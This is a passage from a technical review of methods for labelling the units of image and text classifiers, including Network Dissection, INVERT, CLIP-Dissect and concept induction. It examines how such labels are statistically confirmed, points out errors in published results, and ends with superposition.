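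In the lowest activation range, 93% of the units the researchers sampled from ResNet-18 had formulas like "black OR blue OR grey". They found similar formulas in every range of untrained networks, so these are what the search returns when units have learned no concepts. The lowest range also had the highest scores, with an average IoU of 0.27 compared with 0.09 in the highest range, because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. An IoU therefore means little without an untrained network's score under the same conditions.

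La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. One unit had formulas for a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different activation levels. By their strict standard, one unrelated formula out of five makes a unit polysemantic, and they warn that the judgement is subjective. Still, concept induction may miss a good deal because it leaves out the middle of each unit's range.

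Beam search does not always find the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) wrote a search that can skip most formulas without missing the best one. It computes an upper limit on the score that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if that limit is below a score another formula is guaranteed to reach. With Broden's labels and formulas of three concepts, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

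Where the two searches disagreed in ResNet-18, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. But most of the disagreements involved different concepts, so a tiny gain in score could change how a reader would describe the unit. In one case the concepts stayed the same but "(table OR sink) AND white" became "(white AND table) OR sink", which no longer requires the sink to be white. La Rosa and Gilpin also found formulas with untested parts. One excluded dining rooms from a unit's response to ball pits, but no picture in the dataset showed a ball pit in a dining room.

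These errors arise when several concepts apply to the same pixel. A class hierarchy would make that happen everywhere, since every dog pixel is also an animal pixel, so beam search with a hierarchy would probably miss some of the best formulas. The full search took about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, roughly the same as ordinary beam search, which makes it practical for a few important units.

The annotations can matter more than the search. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel of a picture a word from a given list. A user can therefore look for any concept in any set of pictures. On ADE20K, formulas based on the model's labels had about the same IoUs as formulas based on human labels, but often used different concepts. In the highest activation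 range, only 56% of the concepts were the same.

Some of the differences were plain errors, such as tanks that the model took for arcade machines. Others were matters of wording or level of detail, such as "CD player" against "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet to look for broader classes that would reconcile the two sets. They attributed 12% of the concepts to differences in level of detail, but WordNet could reconcile only 4%. It had no suitable link even for "cushion" and "pillow". (They mention an earlier method, by Massidda and Bacciu, which does use a hierarchy in the search itself, so that pixels labelled "cat" also count as "animal".)

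The same study shows that a bad label can get a high score. When the researchers tested a bird species classifier on ADE20K's photographs of rooms and streets, one of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. This is higher than any of the scores featured on the Network Dissection page. Pool tables are irrelevant to classifying birds, but they happened to activate one of the classifier's units, and there were no bird photographs from which to find a better label. Labels from the segmentation model allowed the researchers to use bird photographs. A hundred participants then rated the relevance of the concepts at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for those from ADE20K.

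### INVERT: ranking whole pictures

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, dropped the pixels altogether. Their method, INVERT, needs only pictures with class labels and one activation per picture. It scores a concept by how well the unit's activations separate pictures of it from all other pictures. The measure is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC:

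AUC(k, c) = (number of pairs in which the picture with *c* has the higher activation) / (number of all pairs),

where each pair consists of one picture with *c* and one without it. Suppose three dog pictures have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and two other pictures have 3 and 0. There are six pairs. The dog picture wins five of them and loses only the pair 1 and 3, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A unit that perfectly separates the two groups scores 1, and random activations score about 0.5.

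AUC needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the activations. A unit that activates for every picture can still have an AUC of 1 if pictures of the concept activate it more than any other pictures do. AUC is therefore a poor substitute for a non-target activation rate.

Of the methods in this section, INVERT makes the most direct use of a class hierarchy. Bykov and colleagues labelled 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 473 broader classes from WordNet, in addition to their 1,000 original classes. INVERT can match a unit to a class of either kind, or use beam search to combine classes into a formula.

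Left to itself, the search mostly chose narrow classes. The researchers therefore added a setting that requires a label to apply to some minimum share of the photographs. For one unit of ResNet-18, raising the minimum changed the result as follows:

| Formula | Share of photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
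| public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

The hierarchy supplies "truck" and "motor vehicle", but the user decides how general the label should be, and each step up the hierarchy reduces accuracy somewhat. Even the narrowest formula is less exact than an AUC of 0.960 may make it seem. For each of the about 150 photographs it applies to, on average about 2,000 of the other 49,850 activate the unit more strongly.

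INVERT includes a significance test because a label with a low score might be a coincidence. The AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which can be used to calculate the probability of seeing such a large difference if the concept had no connection with the activations. For one unit, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005. The test is most useful for a label chosen in advance. With 1,473 candidates, about 74 would pass the usual 0.05 level by chance, even for a unit with random activations, and INVERT reports the best of them. A researcher should correct for the number of candidates or test the label again on new pictures.

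Bykov and colleagues measured accuracy by labelling the output units of image classifiers, where the correct label for each unit is its class name. INVERT was correct for 73% to 87% of these units, depending on the network, and Network Dissection for about 19%. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangles around the objects instead of their outlines. On two networks trained to outline objects, both methods were correct at least 95% of the time.

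INVERT can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, but adding one can take few images. It first labelled unit 154 of ResNet-18 "African chameleon". The researchers suspected that networks trained on ImageNet respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 photographs with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. INVERT then labelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit has one of the three largest weights towards the answer "carton".

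### Labels from vision-language models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers. They were trained to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any picture. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses these scores in place of annotations. It takes the network to be labelled, a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of common English words, and returns one word per unit.

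The program first scores every word against every picture with CLIP. It then records the unit's activation on each picture, and finally picks the word whose scores best match the activations. In its simpler form, the matching rule is

score(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ log p(t),

where B_k is the set of pictures that most activate unit *k*, p(t | B_k) is CLIP's probability that word *t* fits all of them, and p(t) is the average of this probability over the units in the layer. The second term penalizes words that would fit almost any unit, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The version that Oikarinen and Weng recommend uses the top 100 pictures and gives slightly less weight to those further down the list.

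The rule gave the right name to 95% of ResNet-50's 1,000 output units when the word list was the ImageNet class names. Cosine similarity, a simpler way to compare the two sets of numbers, gave the right name to 16%. The method labelled five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Hidden units are harder to label than output units. In a check of 500 random hidden units, the researchers found a good match for 65.5%.

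CLIP-Dissect can name a unit's concept even when none of the pictures show it. With a collection that contained no dogs or birds, it still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It chose the label "heron" based on pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. No method based on annotations could do this. But the label can then depend entirely on how similar CLIP rates the pictures to herons, with no picture of a heron as evidence.

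CLIP-Dissect looks mainly at the pictures that activate a unit, so it can confuse a concept with whatever appears beside it. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add pictures that should activate the unit but don't. For each of a unit's top 30 pictures, their program finds the most similar picture, according to CLIP, whose activation is below the unit's average. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are CLIP's lists of numbers for the two pictures, scaled to length 1, the program computes

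v = φ⁺ − γ (φ⁺ · φ⁻) φ⁻.

With γ = 1, this removes the first list's entire component in the direction of the second. The program averages the results, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations, and chooses the text that fits best.

One example comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. Nearly all the pictures that most strongly activated one feature showed a spider on a web. Other methods gave the feature labels such as "spider". The matched pictures showed spiders and insects without webs, so the contrastive method chose "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly.

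The subtraction can also remove too much. Another feature responded to elephants, and its matched pictures showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting what the pictures had in common removed most of the animal content, and the program labelled the feature "elephant tree", which is a plant. Halving γ changed the label to "African elephant".

Bouanani and colleagues measured success by generating pictures from each label and recording how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a share of its highest activation. With the same list of candidate labels, the contrastive method beat CLIP-Dissect by one to four percentage points on all four sets of units and features. On photographs of skin lesions, the full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect, because the matched pictures were so alike that subtracting them removed most of the useful information. The half-strength version did better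 than CLIP-Dissect, but only after another model had used both sets of pictures to generate better labels.

### An open vocabulary or a curated hierarchy

The methods differ in what a user has to provide and in whether the search can use links between classes.

| Method | What goes in | Score | What comes out | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | Pictures with object names | Coverage | Class expression | Yes |
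| Network Dissection | Pictures with labelled pixels | IoU | One concept | No |
| Compositional explanations | Pictures with labelled pixels | IoU | One formula, or one per activation range | Not in the standard version |
| Open-vocabulary formulas | Pictures, concept list, segmentation model | IoU | One formula per activation range | Only to analyse disagreements |
| INVERT | Pictures with class labels | AUC | Concept or formula | Yes |
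| CLIP-Dissect | Pictures, word list, CLIP | Fit to top pictures | One word | No |
| Contrastive labelling | Pictures, candidate labels, CLIP | Fit after subtraction | Word or phrase | No |

An open vocabulary covers more concepts than a curated hierarchy because adding a concept requires only its name, whereas a hierarchy also needs labelled pictures. But a longer list does not necessarily contain the right concepts. Oikarinen and Weng compared their labels for ImageNet output units with the true class names, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average score rose from 0.42 with 3,000 common words to 0.53 with 20,000, and to 0.97 with ImageNet's own class names.

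A hierarchy makes a label easier to trace. If INVERT labels a unit "truck", a critic can list the photographs that counted as trucks, find the WordNet link that classed each one as a truck, and recompute the AUC. If a link is wrong, the critic can remove it and run the search again. CLIP's preference for "elephant tree" over "elephant" depends on millions of weights, so a critic can't correct it by removing a single link.

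Bykov and colleagues object that methods like CLIP-Dissect explain one opaque network with the help of another. Tests of the labels can also depend on such networks. Bouanani and colleagues used CLIP to choose the matched pictures and the labels, a picture generator to test them, and a model similar to CLIP for a further test. If these models all associate spiders with webs, the tests may not reveal it. Oikarinen and Weng reply in effect that relying on another network is also an advantage, because anyone can swap in a better model and get better labels without new annotations. That is true for ordinary photographs, but they concede that their method may fail on specialist material such as astronomical images.

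Errors in CLIP's similarity scores usually aren't visible, whereas anyone who opens an ADE20K photograph can see that the annotators left out a crosswalk. Human annotation is still partly opaque, because nobody can ask the annotators why they left it out.

The two approaches work best in sequence, using an open vocabulary to find candidate concepts and then labelled examples to test them. Bykov and colleagues found the watermark unit only because they already suspected watermarks and had made labelled examples. Fifty labelled photographs of each kind were enough for that test.

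## Checking a label against new examples

A search over two million classes will nearly always find one that fits a given set of photographs, so a good fit is weak evidence about the unit. Dalal and colleagues treat each of ECII's labels as a hypothesis and test it on pictures from the web that were not used in the search.

### The confirmation test

The researchers search Google Images for a unit's label and download up to 200 of the first results. They set aside a fifth of the pictures and run the rest through the network. If at least 80% of those activate the unit, they call the label *confirmed*. They concede that the 80% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also doesn't measure how the unit responds to other kinds of pictures.

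They then use the Mann–Whitney U test on the pictures they kept back, comparing the unit's activations on its own concept with its activations on pictures for the other labels. INVERT's p-values come from the same test. A label passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

For unit 1, the search for "cross_walk" produced 233 usable pictures. Of the 186 used for confirmation, 88.7% activated the unit, which is enough to confirm the label. Of the 47 kept back, 43 (91.5%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the pictures for other labels. The median activation was 4.13 on the crosswalk pictures and zero on the others, and the p-value was below 0.00001. The crosswalk pictures that did not activate the unit were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign, so some of the misses are probably due to poor search results.

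Unit 0, labelled "building", shows why the confirmation rule isn't enough. It activated for 89.0% of its confirmation pictures, slightly more than unit 1 did. But on the pictures kept back, it activated for 81.0% of the building pictures and 73.4% of the others, with a p-value of 0.0995. If we take one building picture and one other picture at random, the building picture activates the unit more strongly only about 56% of the time. Of the 20 units with confirmed labels, only unit 0 failed this comparison.

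### What counts as activating

A note under the article's table of results defines these rates as the share of pictures that activate a unit above 80% of its maximum. That definition can't be right, because the table of error margins lists many of the same figures, including the 89.024% for "building", in a column for activations above zero.

Unit 1's activations confirm that a picture "activates" a unit if it produces any value above zero. If 91.5% of the crosswalk pictures had exceeded 8.72, which is 80% of the unit's maximum, their mean activation would have been at least about 8, but Dalal and colleagues report a mean of 4.17.

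ECII derives a label from what the strongest activations have in common, but the test counts any activation, however weak, as a success. This difference matters a lot for unit 43, "central reservation", because its strong activations are much more specific to the label than its weak ones. The unit activates at least slightly for 85.0% of pictures without a central reservation, but above 40% of its maximum for only 19.7% of them, and above 60% for 2.9%.

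A higher threshold also misses more examples of the concept, and the published tables give target rates only for activations above zero. For unit 1, the 40% mark is 4.36, which is higher than the median activation on crosswalk pictures, so a threshold set there would miss more than half of them.

### Three sets of labels for the same units

Dalal and colleagues ran the same test on labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. Fifty of the network's 64 units were active.

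| Source of labels | Units with a confirmed label | Units that also passed the Mann–Whitney test | Distinct confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

GPT-4 labelled the most units, and concept induction produced the most distinct labels. (GPT-4 probably deserves one more success. The article gives unit 31 a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to 0.016, so somebody seems to have misplaced a decimal point.)

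The researchers conclude, mainly from the number of distinct labels, that concept induction did best. That number may not be the right basis for comparison. Most of the confirmed labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 name scenes that the network had learned to tell apart, such as bathrooms and bedrooms. The units sit in the last layer before the scene scores, so several of them may well respond to bathrooms in general. If so, "bathroom" is the correct label for each of them, and labelling each with a different bathroom fixture would be worse. GPT-4's 14 labels also include near-duplicates, such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene".

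Non-target rates don't favour concept induction either. In the comparison on held-out pictures, the confirmed units activated for an average of 57% of non-target pictures under concept induction's labels, 54% under CLIP-Dissect's and 49% under GPT-4's. These averages cover different units and different pictures, because each method's non-target pictures came from searches for its own other labels. Even so, they give little support to the claim that concept induction found more precise labels.

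Unit 18 has the most awkward result. ECII labelled it "slope", CLIP-Dissect "dining" and GPT-4 "Outdoor Scenery". Each label had a target activation rate of 92% or 93% and passed the Mann–Whitney test, though it is hard to see how one unit could detect both dining and outdoor scenery. The unit activates for roughly 70% of all pictures, so many labels would reach the 80% mark, and they would then need only a moderate advantage over the non-target pictures to pass.

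Unit 1 has a milder version of the problem. GPT-4's label for it, "Street Scene", had a target rate of 92.1% and a non-target rate of 29.9%, almost the same as the figures for "cross_walk". Both labels pass the test, so it can't show which is better. Photographs of streets without crosswalks would help, but a search for other units' labels would return them only by chance.

### What people preferred

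In the separate study with sets of photographs, people generally found GPT-4's descriptions more accurate than ECII's. Dalal and colleagues showed participants two groups of photographs and two lists of seven concepts, and asked which list better described the difference between the groups. They used answers from the 265 participants who passed the attention checks.

Participants preferred GPT-4's lists for 31 of the 45 pairs of scenes and ECII's for 12, and two pairs were tied. Lists written by people received 69% of the votes when compared with GPT-4's and 83% when compared with ECII's. The results varied greatly between pairs. For hotel rooms and aircraft cockpits, participants preferred ECII's list by 79 votes to 11. GPT-4's lists sometimes included a general theme that was absent from the scenes, such as "Public Transport" for a comparison between beauty salons and forest paths.

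The participants judged descriptions of photographs and never saw a unit's activations. Their votes show which descriptions people find accurate, but an accurate description can be unrelated to what activates a unit.

The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, CLIP from 2021, and the design of ResNet50V2, the network under study, from 2016. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes like the public transport one, so the comparison is a poor guide to which approach would work best today.

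### Error margins and how to read them

Someone who knows that unit 62 has the label "buffet" may want to use it as a buffet detector. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, propose to give each such detector an error margin, which is its non-target activation rate. They took ECII's three best labels for each unit and measured the rate at four thresholds. For "buffet", 32.7% of pictures without a buffet activated unit 62 above zero, 12.4% above 20% of its maximum, 3.7% above 40% and 0.8% above 60%. (They also computed margins for groups of units that activate together.)

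Dalal and colleagues say the network has detected a buffet if a new picture activates unit 62 above the 20% mark. They interpret the 12.4% as the approximate upper limit on how often this detection is wrong.

The number doesn't support that interpretation. It is the share of buffet-free pictures that activate the unit. The chance that a detection is wrong is the share of activating pictures that are buffet-free, and this depends on how common buffets are. Let *p* be the share of pictures that show the concept, *t* the target activation rate and *f* the non-target activation rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a detection is right is

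P(concept | activation) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

For activations above zero, unit 62 has t = 0.836 and f = 0.327. If half of the pictures show a buffet, a detection is right 0.836/(0.836 + 0.327) = 72% of the time. If only one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, then in a set of 10,000 pictures, about 84 of the 100 buffets activate the unit, but so do about 3,240 of the 9,900 other pictures. A detection is then right only about 2.5% of the time, even though t and f have not changed.

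The target rate above the 20% mark is unpublished, but it can't exceed the 83.6% for activations above zero. Even at 83.6%, more than half of all pictures would have to show a buffet for at most 12.4% of detections to be wrong, and few photograph collections are likely to contain that high a proportion.

### Do the margins hold on other photographs?

Dalal and colleagues checked their 132 margins (33 concepts at four thresholds each) on the 1,050 ADE20K photographs with added annotations. They expected each non-target rate on ADE20K to be no higher than the rate from Google's pictures.

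The rate was higher in 43 of the 132 cases. For "buffet" at the 20% threshold, it was 25.8% instead of 12.4%. For "cross_walk" at the 40% threshold, it was 9.8% instead of 1.5%.

The four ADE20K percentages for "buffet" are all consistent with 887 photographs without a buffet, which leaves at most 163 with one. At the 20% threshold, 229 of the 887 activated unit 62. Even if all 163 photographs with a buffet also activated it, 229 of the 392 detections (58%) would be wrong, compared with the 12.4% allowed under the published interpretation.

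The researchers nevertheless conclude that the margins hold, since the rates mostly fell between Google's pictures and ADE20K. The drop is often large. For "building and dome" at the 20% threshold, the rate fell from 45.1% to 5.9%. But the margins are weak limits, because the rate on ADE20K was higher than predicted for 21 of the 72 that the later article by Dalal and colleagues lists as statistically confirmed, including the one for "cross_walk" at 40%.

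The change in rates is unsurprising, because a non-target rate depends on both the unit and the pictures that lack the concept. A crosswalk unit that reacts to roads will have a low non-target rate on photographs of kitchens and a high one on photographs of motorways. Anyone using unit 1 as a detector would need to measure its rates on the kind of photographs they plan to give it.

"Buffet" may also have been tested in the wrong sense. ECII's top label for unit 62 was "sideboard", which failed the confirmation test with a target rate of 21.0%. In WordNet, "buffet" and "sideboard" are synonyms for the same piece of furniture, so ECII may well have taken both labels from the same annotations. However, a web search for "buffet" presumably returns mostly pictures of food on long tables. If so, the 83.6% supports "buffet" as a label for the meal, not for the furniture.

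### Repeating the experiment

All these results come from one trained network. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler automated the procedure and repeated it on five sets of ADE20K scenes, training a new ResNet50V2 on each. For each label, they collected 100 pictures from the web and used 80 for confirmation and 20 for the Mann–Whitney test.

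| Scenes | Units that also passed the Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|
| The original ten | 15 |
| Ten others, such as offices, attics and snowy mountains | 17 |
| Ten more, such as beaches, castles and closets | 15 |
| All thirty | 19 |
| Fifty | 7 |

The original study had 19, so the method has worked more than once. The drop at fifty scenes came mostly from the 80% rule, which only eight units satisfied. Akkamahadevi and colleagues suggest that the added scenes had too few training pictures and were too similar. A layer of 64 units may also rely more on combinations of units when it has to separate fifty scenes, which would leave fewer single units with a clean label.

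The table counts units, and many of them share a label. In the network trained on offices, attics and snowy mountains, ten of the 17 successful units have the label "Mountain". The snowy mountains were the only outdoor scene in that set. Those ten units may respond to outdoor scenes in general, and the test would hardly reveal this because the other units' labels mostly name things found indoors.

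The same thing happened on SUN2012, the other collection of scene photographs. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of those units passed the Mann–Whitney test, the best result of any replication with scene photographs. The network, InceptionV3, was also more accurate than the original one. Six of the 29 units are labelled "snowy_mountain", which is again one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognize.

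Labels also changed when the researchers retrained a network on the original ten scenes. Akkamahadevi and colleagues note that unit 22's label went from "skyscraper" to "Bus and Autobus", and they attribute this to randomness in training and to concept induction's sensitivity to small differences. Training starts from random weights, so unit 22 in the new network doesn't correspond to unit 22 in the old one, and comparing their labels isn't quite fair to the method.

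It is better to compare the full lists of labels, ignoring the unit numbers. Of the labels that passed in the original network, only "skyscraper", "night table" and "mountain, bushes" passed again word for word. "Cross_walk" is missing from the new list. Some of the other labels are similar, such as "flusher, soap_dish" and "Flusher and Spigot". Two networks with the same design and training scenes may divide bathroom features among their units differently, or ECII may pick different fixtures from nearly identical activations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require matching units across the two networks by their activations on the same photographs.

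### Labels for a text classifier

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) applied the test to a small network that sorts news items into world, sports, business and technology. The network is an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, and it classifies 90% of test items correctly. As with the scene classifier, they studied a layer of 64 units and used the 80% and 20% thresholds to sort inputs into positives and negatives.

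They labelled each unit without concept induction, by picking out words characteristic of the positives and uncommon in the negatives and looking up each word's most common noun meaning in WordNet. They then had GPT-4 write 20 sentences containing the label's concepts and 20 without them, and used half of each set for confirmation. Of the 53 units with usable labels, 31 reached the 80% mark. On the remaining sentences, 25 of the 31 reached it again, and 23 also passed the Mann–Whitney test.

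The labels follow the four news topics closely. Seven of the 25 units have some version of the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", and another seven have labels about games and leagues. These units may well respond to world news or sports news in general. Sentences about elections in Brazil would be a good test of the Iraq label, because they are world news but don't mention Iraq.

The published z-scores also contradict the activation rates for 15 of the 25 units. With ten target and ten non-target sentences, the most extreme possible z-score is −3.78, which requires every target sentence to activate the unit more strongly than every non-target sentence. Das and colleagues report this score for 20 units, including those 15. Unit 13, for example, activated for 80% of target sentences and 30% of non-target ones, so three non-target sentences were above the threshold and two target sentences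 were below it. Perhaps the z-scores and activation rates come from different sentences or different code. The rates still support the labels, but the p-values for those 15 units are unreliable.

### A stricter test on farm photographs

A low p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be luck, but with enough pictures even a tiny difference has a low p-value. In their November 2026 study of farm photographs, Dalal and colleagues therefore also set a minimum size for the difference, measured by Cliff's delta. Given pairs of one picture with the property and one without, Cliff's delta is the share in which the picture with the property has the higher activation, minus the share in which it has the lower one. It equals 2·AUC − 1, so it is 0 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers required a delta of at least 0.33, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67.

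The researchers kept 30% of the image patches out of the search and tested the resulting expressions on them. Of the 48,013 pairings of a unit with a kind of visual property, 22,332 had a p-value below 0.05. About two in five of those fell short of the minimum size, leaving 13,164 pairings, or 27.4% of the total, that met both criteria.

The same rule would have rejected a few of the original scene classifier's labels, probably including "slope" and "footboard, chain", whose z-scores correspond to deltas of roughly 0.20 and 0.27.

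The average share of pairings that held up fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest ones. This fits the usual view that early layers respond to textures and late ones to objects, since all the properties were simple measurements of features such as texture and edges. But part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers tested the two most successful kinds of property, edges and Gabor filters (a measure of stripe-like texture), only in the middle layers. They chose which properties to test in which layers by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet.

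Dalal and colleagues also point out that these associations don't establish which properties influence the network's answers. A unit can track the texture of a background patch that the network classifies correctly, even if the texture isn't the reason for the network's answer.

### Generating the test pictures

A web search may find very few pictures for an unusual label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses generated pictures instead, and its method works for labels from any source, including free text. A text-to-image model generates a set of pictures from the label, the network under study processes these along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and a program compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

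CoSy reports two scores. One is the AUC for generated pictures against control photographs. The other is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls.

A few extreme values can't distort the AUC, but only the MAD measures how much more strongly a unit responds to the generated pictures than to the controls. Suppose two units have the same activations on the controls, spread between 0 and 5. One gives 5.1 for every generated picture and the other gives 50. Both have a perfect AUC, but the second has a much higher MAD.

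Generated pictures might affect a network differently from photographs, so Kopf and colleagues tested this on the output units of four classifiers, where the correct labels are known. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges largely overlapped. For ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The average MAD was 6.46 for correct labels and −0.11 for random ones.

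This shows that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from a random one. Choosing between "crosswalk" and "street" is much harder, and the wrong labels that methods produce in practice are usually of that kind. An image model prompted for a crosswalk will generally draw a street around it, so the generated pictures have the same confound as the photographs. Kopf and colleagues found that prompting for a close-up works well for objects, while a plain "photo of" works better for scenes. A close-up of a crosswalk would at least leave out most of the street.

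### How much a measured rate can guarantee

An activation rate from a sample of pictures is an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far off it can be. If *n* pictures are a random sample of all pictures of the concept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured rate differs from the true one by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At a probability of 95%, the limit is 10 percentage points for unit 1's 186 confirmation pictures, 15 for the 80 pictures in the replications, and 43 for the ten sentences in the text study. Other methods give narrower ranges than this conservative inequality, but ten sentences are still too few to establish a rate of 80% precisely. The first 200 results of a Google search also aren't a random sample of any population.

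A similar guarantee is possible for the score that selected the label. If a program chooses the best of K candidates on the same *n* pictures, the 2 in the formula becomes 2K. For two million classes and 1,370 photographs, the limit is about 8 points, so the coverage of 0.994 for "cross_walk" would be at least about 0.91 on new photographs of the same kind. This guarantee is of limited use because an expression that is true of no photograph can also have a coverage of 0.99.

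A label can also be *unstable*, meaning that a slightly different set of photographs would have produced a different label. Researchers usually check for this with the bootstrap. They draw 1,370 photographs at random from the original 1,370, allowing repeats, and run the label search again. They repeat both steps perhaps a hundred times and record the share of runs that produced each label. For unit 1, "cross_walk" came out ahead of "bushes, bush" by only one or two photographs, so a fair number of runs would probably produce "bushes, bush". Reporting both labels with their shares would be more honest than reporting only the top one.

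A stable label can still be wrong, because every run uses the same annotations. If the annotators had marked crosswalks but never kerbs, a unit that responds to kerbs could get the label "cross_walk" in every run.

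## When a concept is spread across many units

Activation rates and Mann–Whitney tests apply to one unit at a time, so they can miss a concept that the layer as a whole encodes clearly.

Suppose a layer has 64 units. On pictures without some concept, the sum that each unit computes varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On pictures with the concept, every unit's average rises to 0.5. The units vary independently of one another. For any single unit, the chance that a picture with the concept gets a higher value than a picture without it is

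AUC = Φ(0.5 / √2) = 0.64,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The unit activates, meaning that its sum is above zero, for 69% of pictures with the concept and 50% of the rest. That fails the 80% rule for confirming a label. The matching Cliff's delta is 0.28, which is also below the minimum of 0.33 in the study of farm photographs.

Now add the 64 sums together. The concept raises the total by 64 × 0.5 = 32. The random variation partly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of only √64 = 8. The two kinds of picture are now four standard deviations apart instead of half of one:

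AUC = Φ(4 / √2) = 0.998.

A cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 16, would sort 97.7% of pictures correctly. A researcher who tested the units separately would reject all 64 labels, although the layer detects the concept almost perfectly.

The units in real layers don't vary independently. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the AUC of the total would fall to 0.85, which is still much higher than any single unit's AUC.

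### Why networks spread concepts out

The best-known explanation is that a network may have more concepts to represent than it has units, so the concepts have to share units. Researchers had speculated about this for some time before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this sharing, which they call *superposition*, in small artificial networks.

They treat a concept as a *direction*, which is a list of numbers, one for each unit, giving the amount that the concept adds to that unit's value. If an input contains several concepts with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the layer's values are

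h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where w₁ is the direction of the first concept, w₂ that of the second, and so on. A concept with a unit to itself has a direction with a single non-zero entry. The concept in the 64-unit example has the same number in all 64 places.

A layer with *m* units has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. If the layer represents more than *m* concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This unwanted signal, called interference, does little damage when concepts are rare, because two overlapping concepts will seldom appear in the same input.

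Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five made-up concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always present together, the network kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a concept at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of full strength. A unit that outputs zero for values below 0.31 can filter out this interference, as long as few concepts appear at once.

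The number of directions in a layer that are *nearly* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units.

Two concepts can even share one unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that rises by 1 for one concept and falls by 1 for another, so a positive value indicates the first concept and a negative value the second. This reading is wrong only when both concepts appear and cancel out, which happens in 1% of inputs if each concept appears independently in 10% of them.

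Concepts can be spread across many units even when there is room for each to have its own, because training doesn't favour single units in some layers. For example, if someone rotated all the vectors that a language model uses for words and applied the reverse rotation to the next set of weights, every output would stay the same, but each unit would now hold a mixture of the old ones. Training that rewards only the outputs therefore favours neither version.

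A rotation would, however, change the outputs of layers that apply a function to each unit separately, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes concepts more likely to line up with individual units, though other pressures may outweigh the effect. The scene classifier probably applies such a function to each of its 64 units, as does the AlexNet layer where random mixing removed 80% of the concepts that had detectors.

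A polysemantic unit is therefore not always a sign of superposition. If two concepts have directions at right angles and both lie at 45° to the units, each unit responds to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own unit. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which random starting weights put several concepts in one unit and training left them there, even though the layers had enough units for every concept. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real network. In the scene classifier, lack of room seems an unlikely cause, because the network has only ten scenes to tell apart and 14 of its 64 units never activate.

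### Groups of units with related labels

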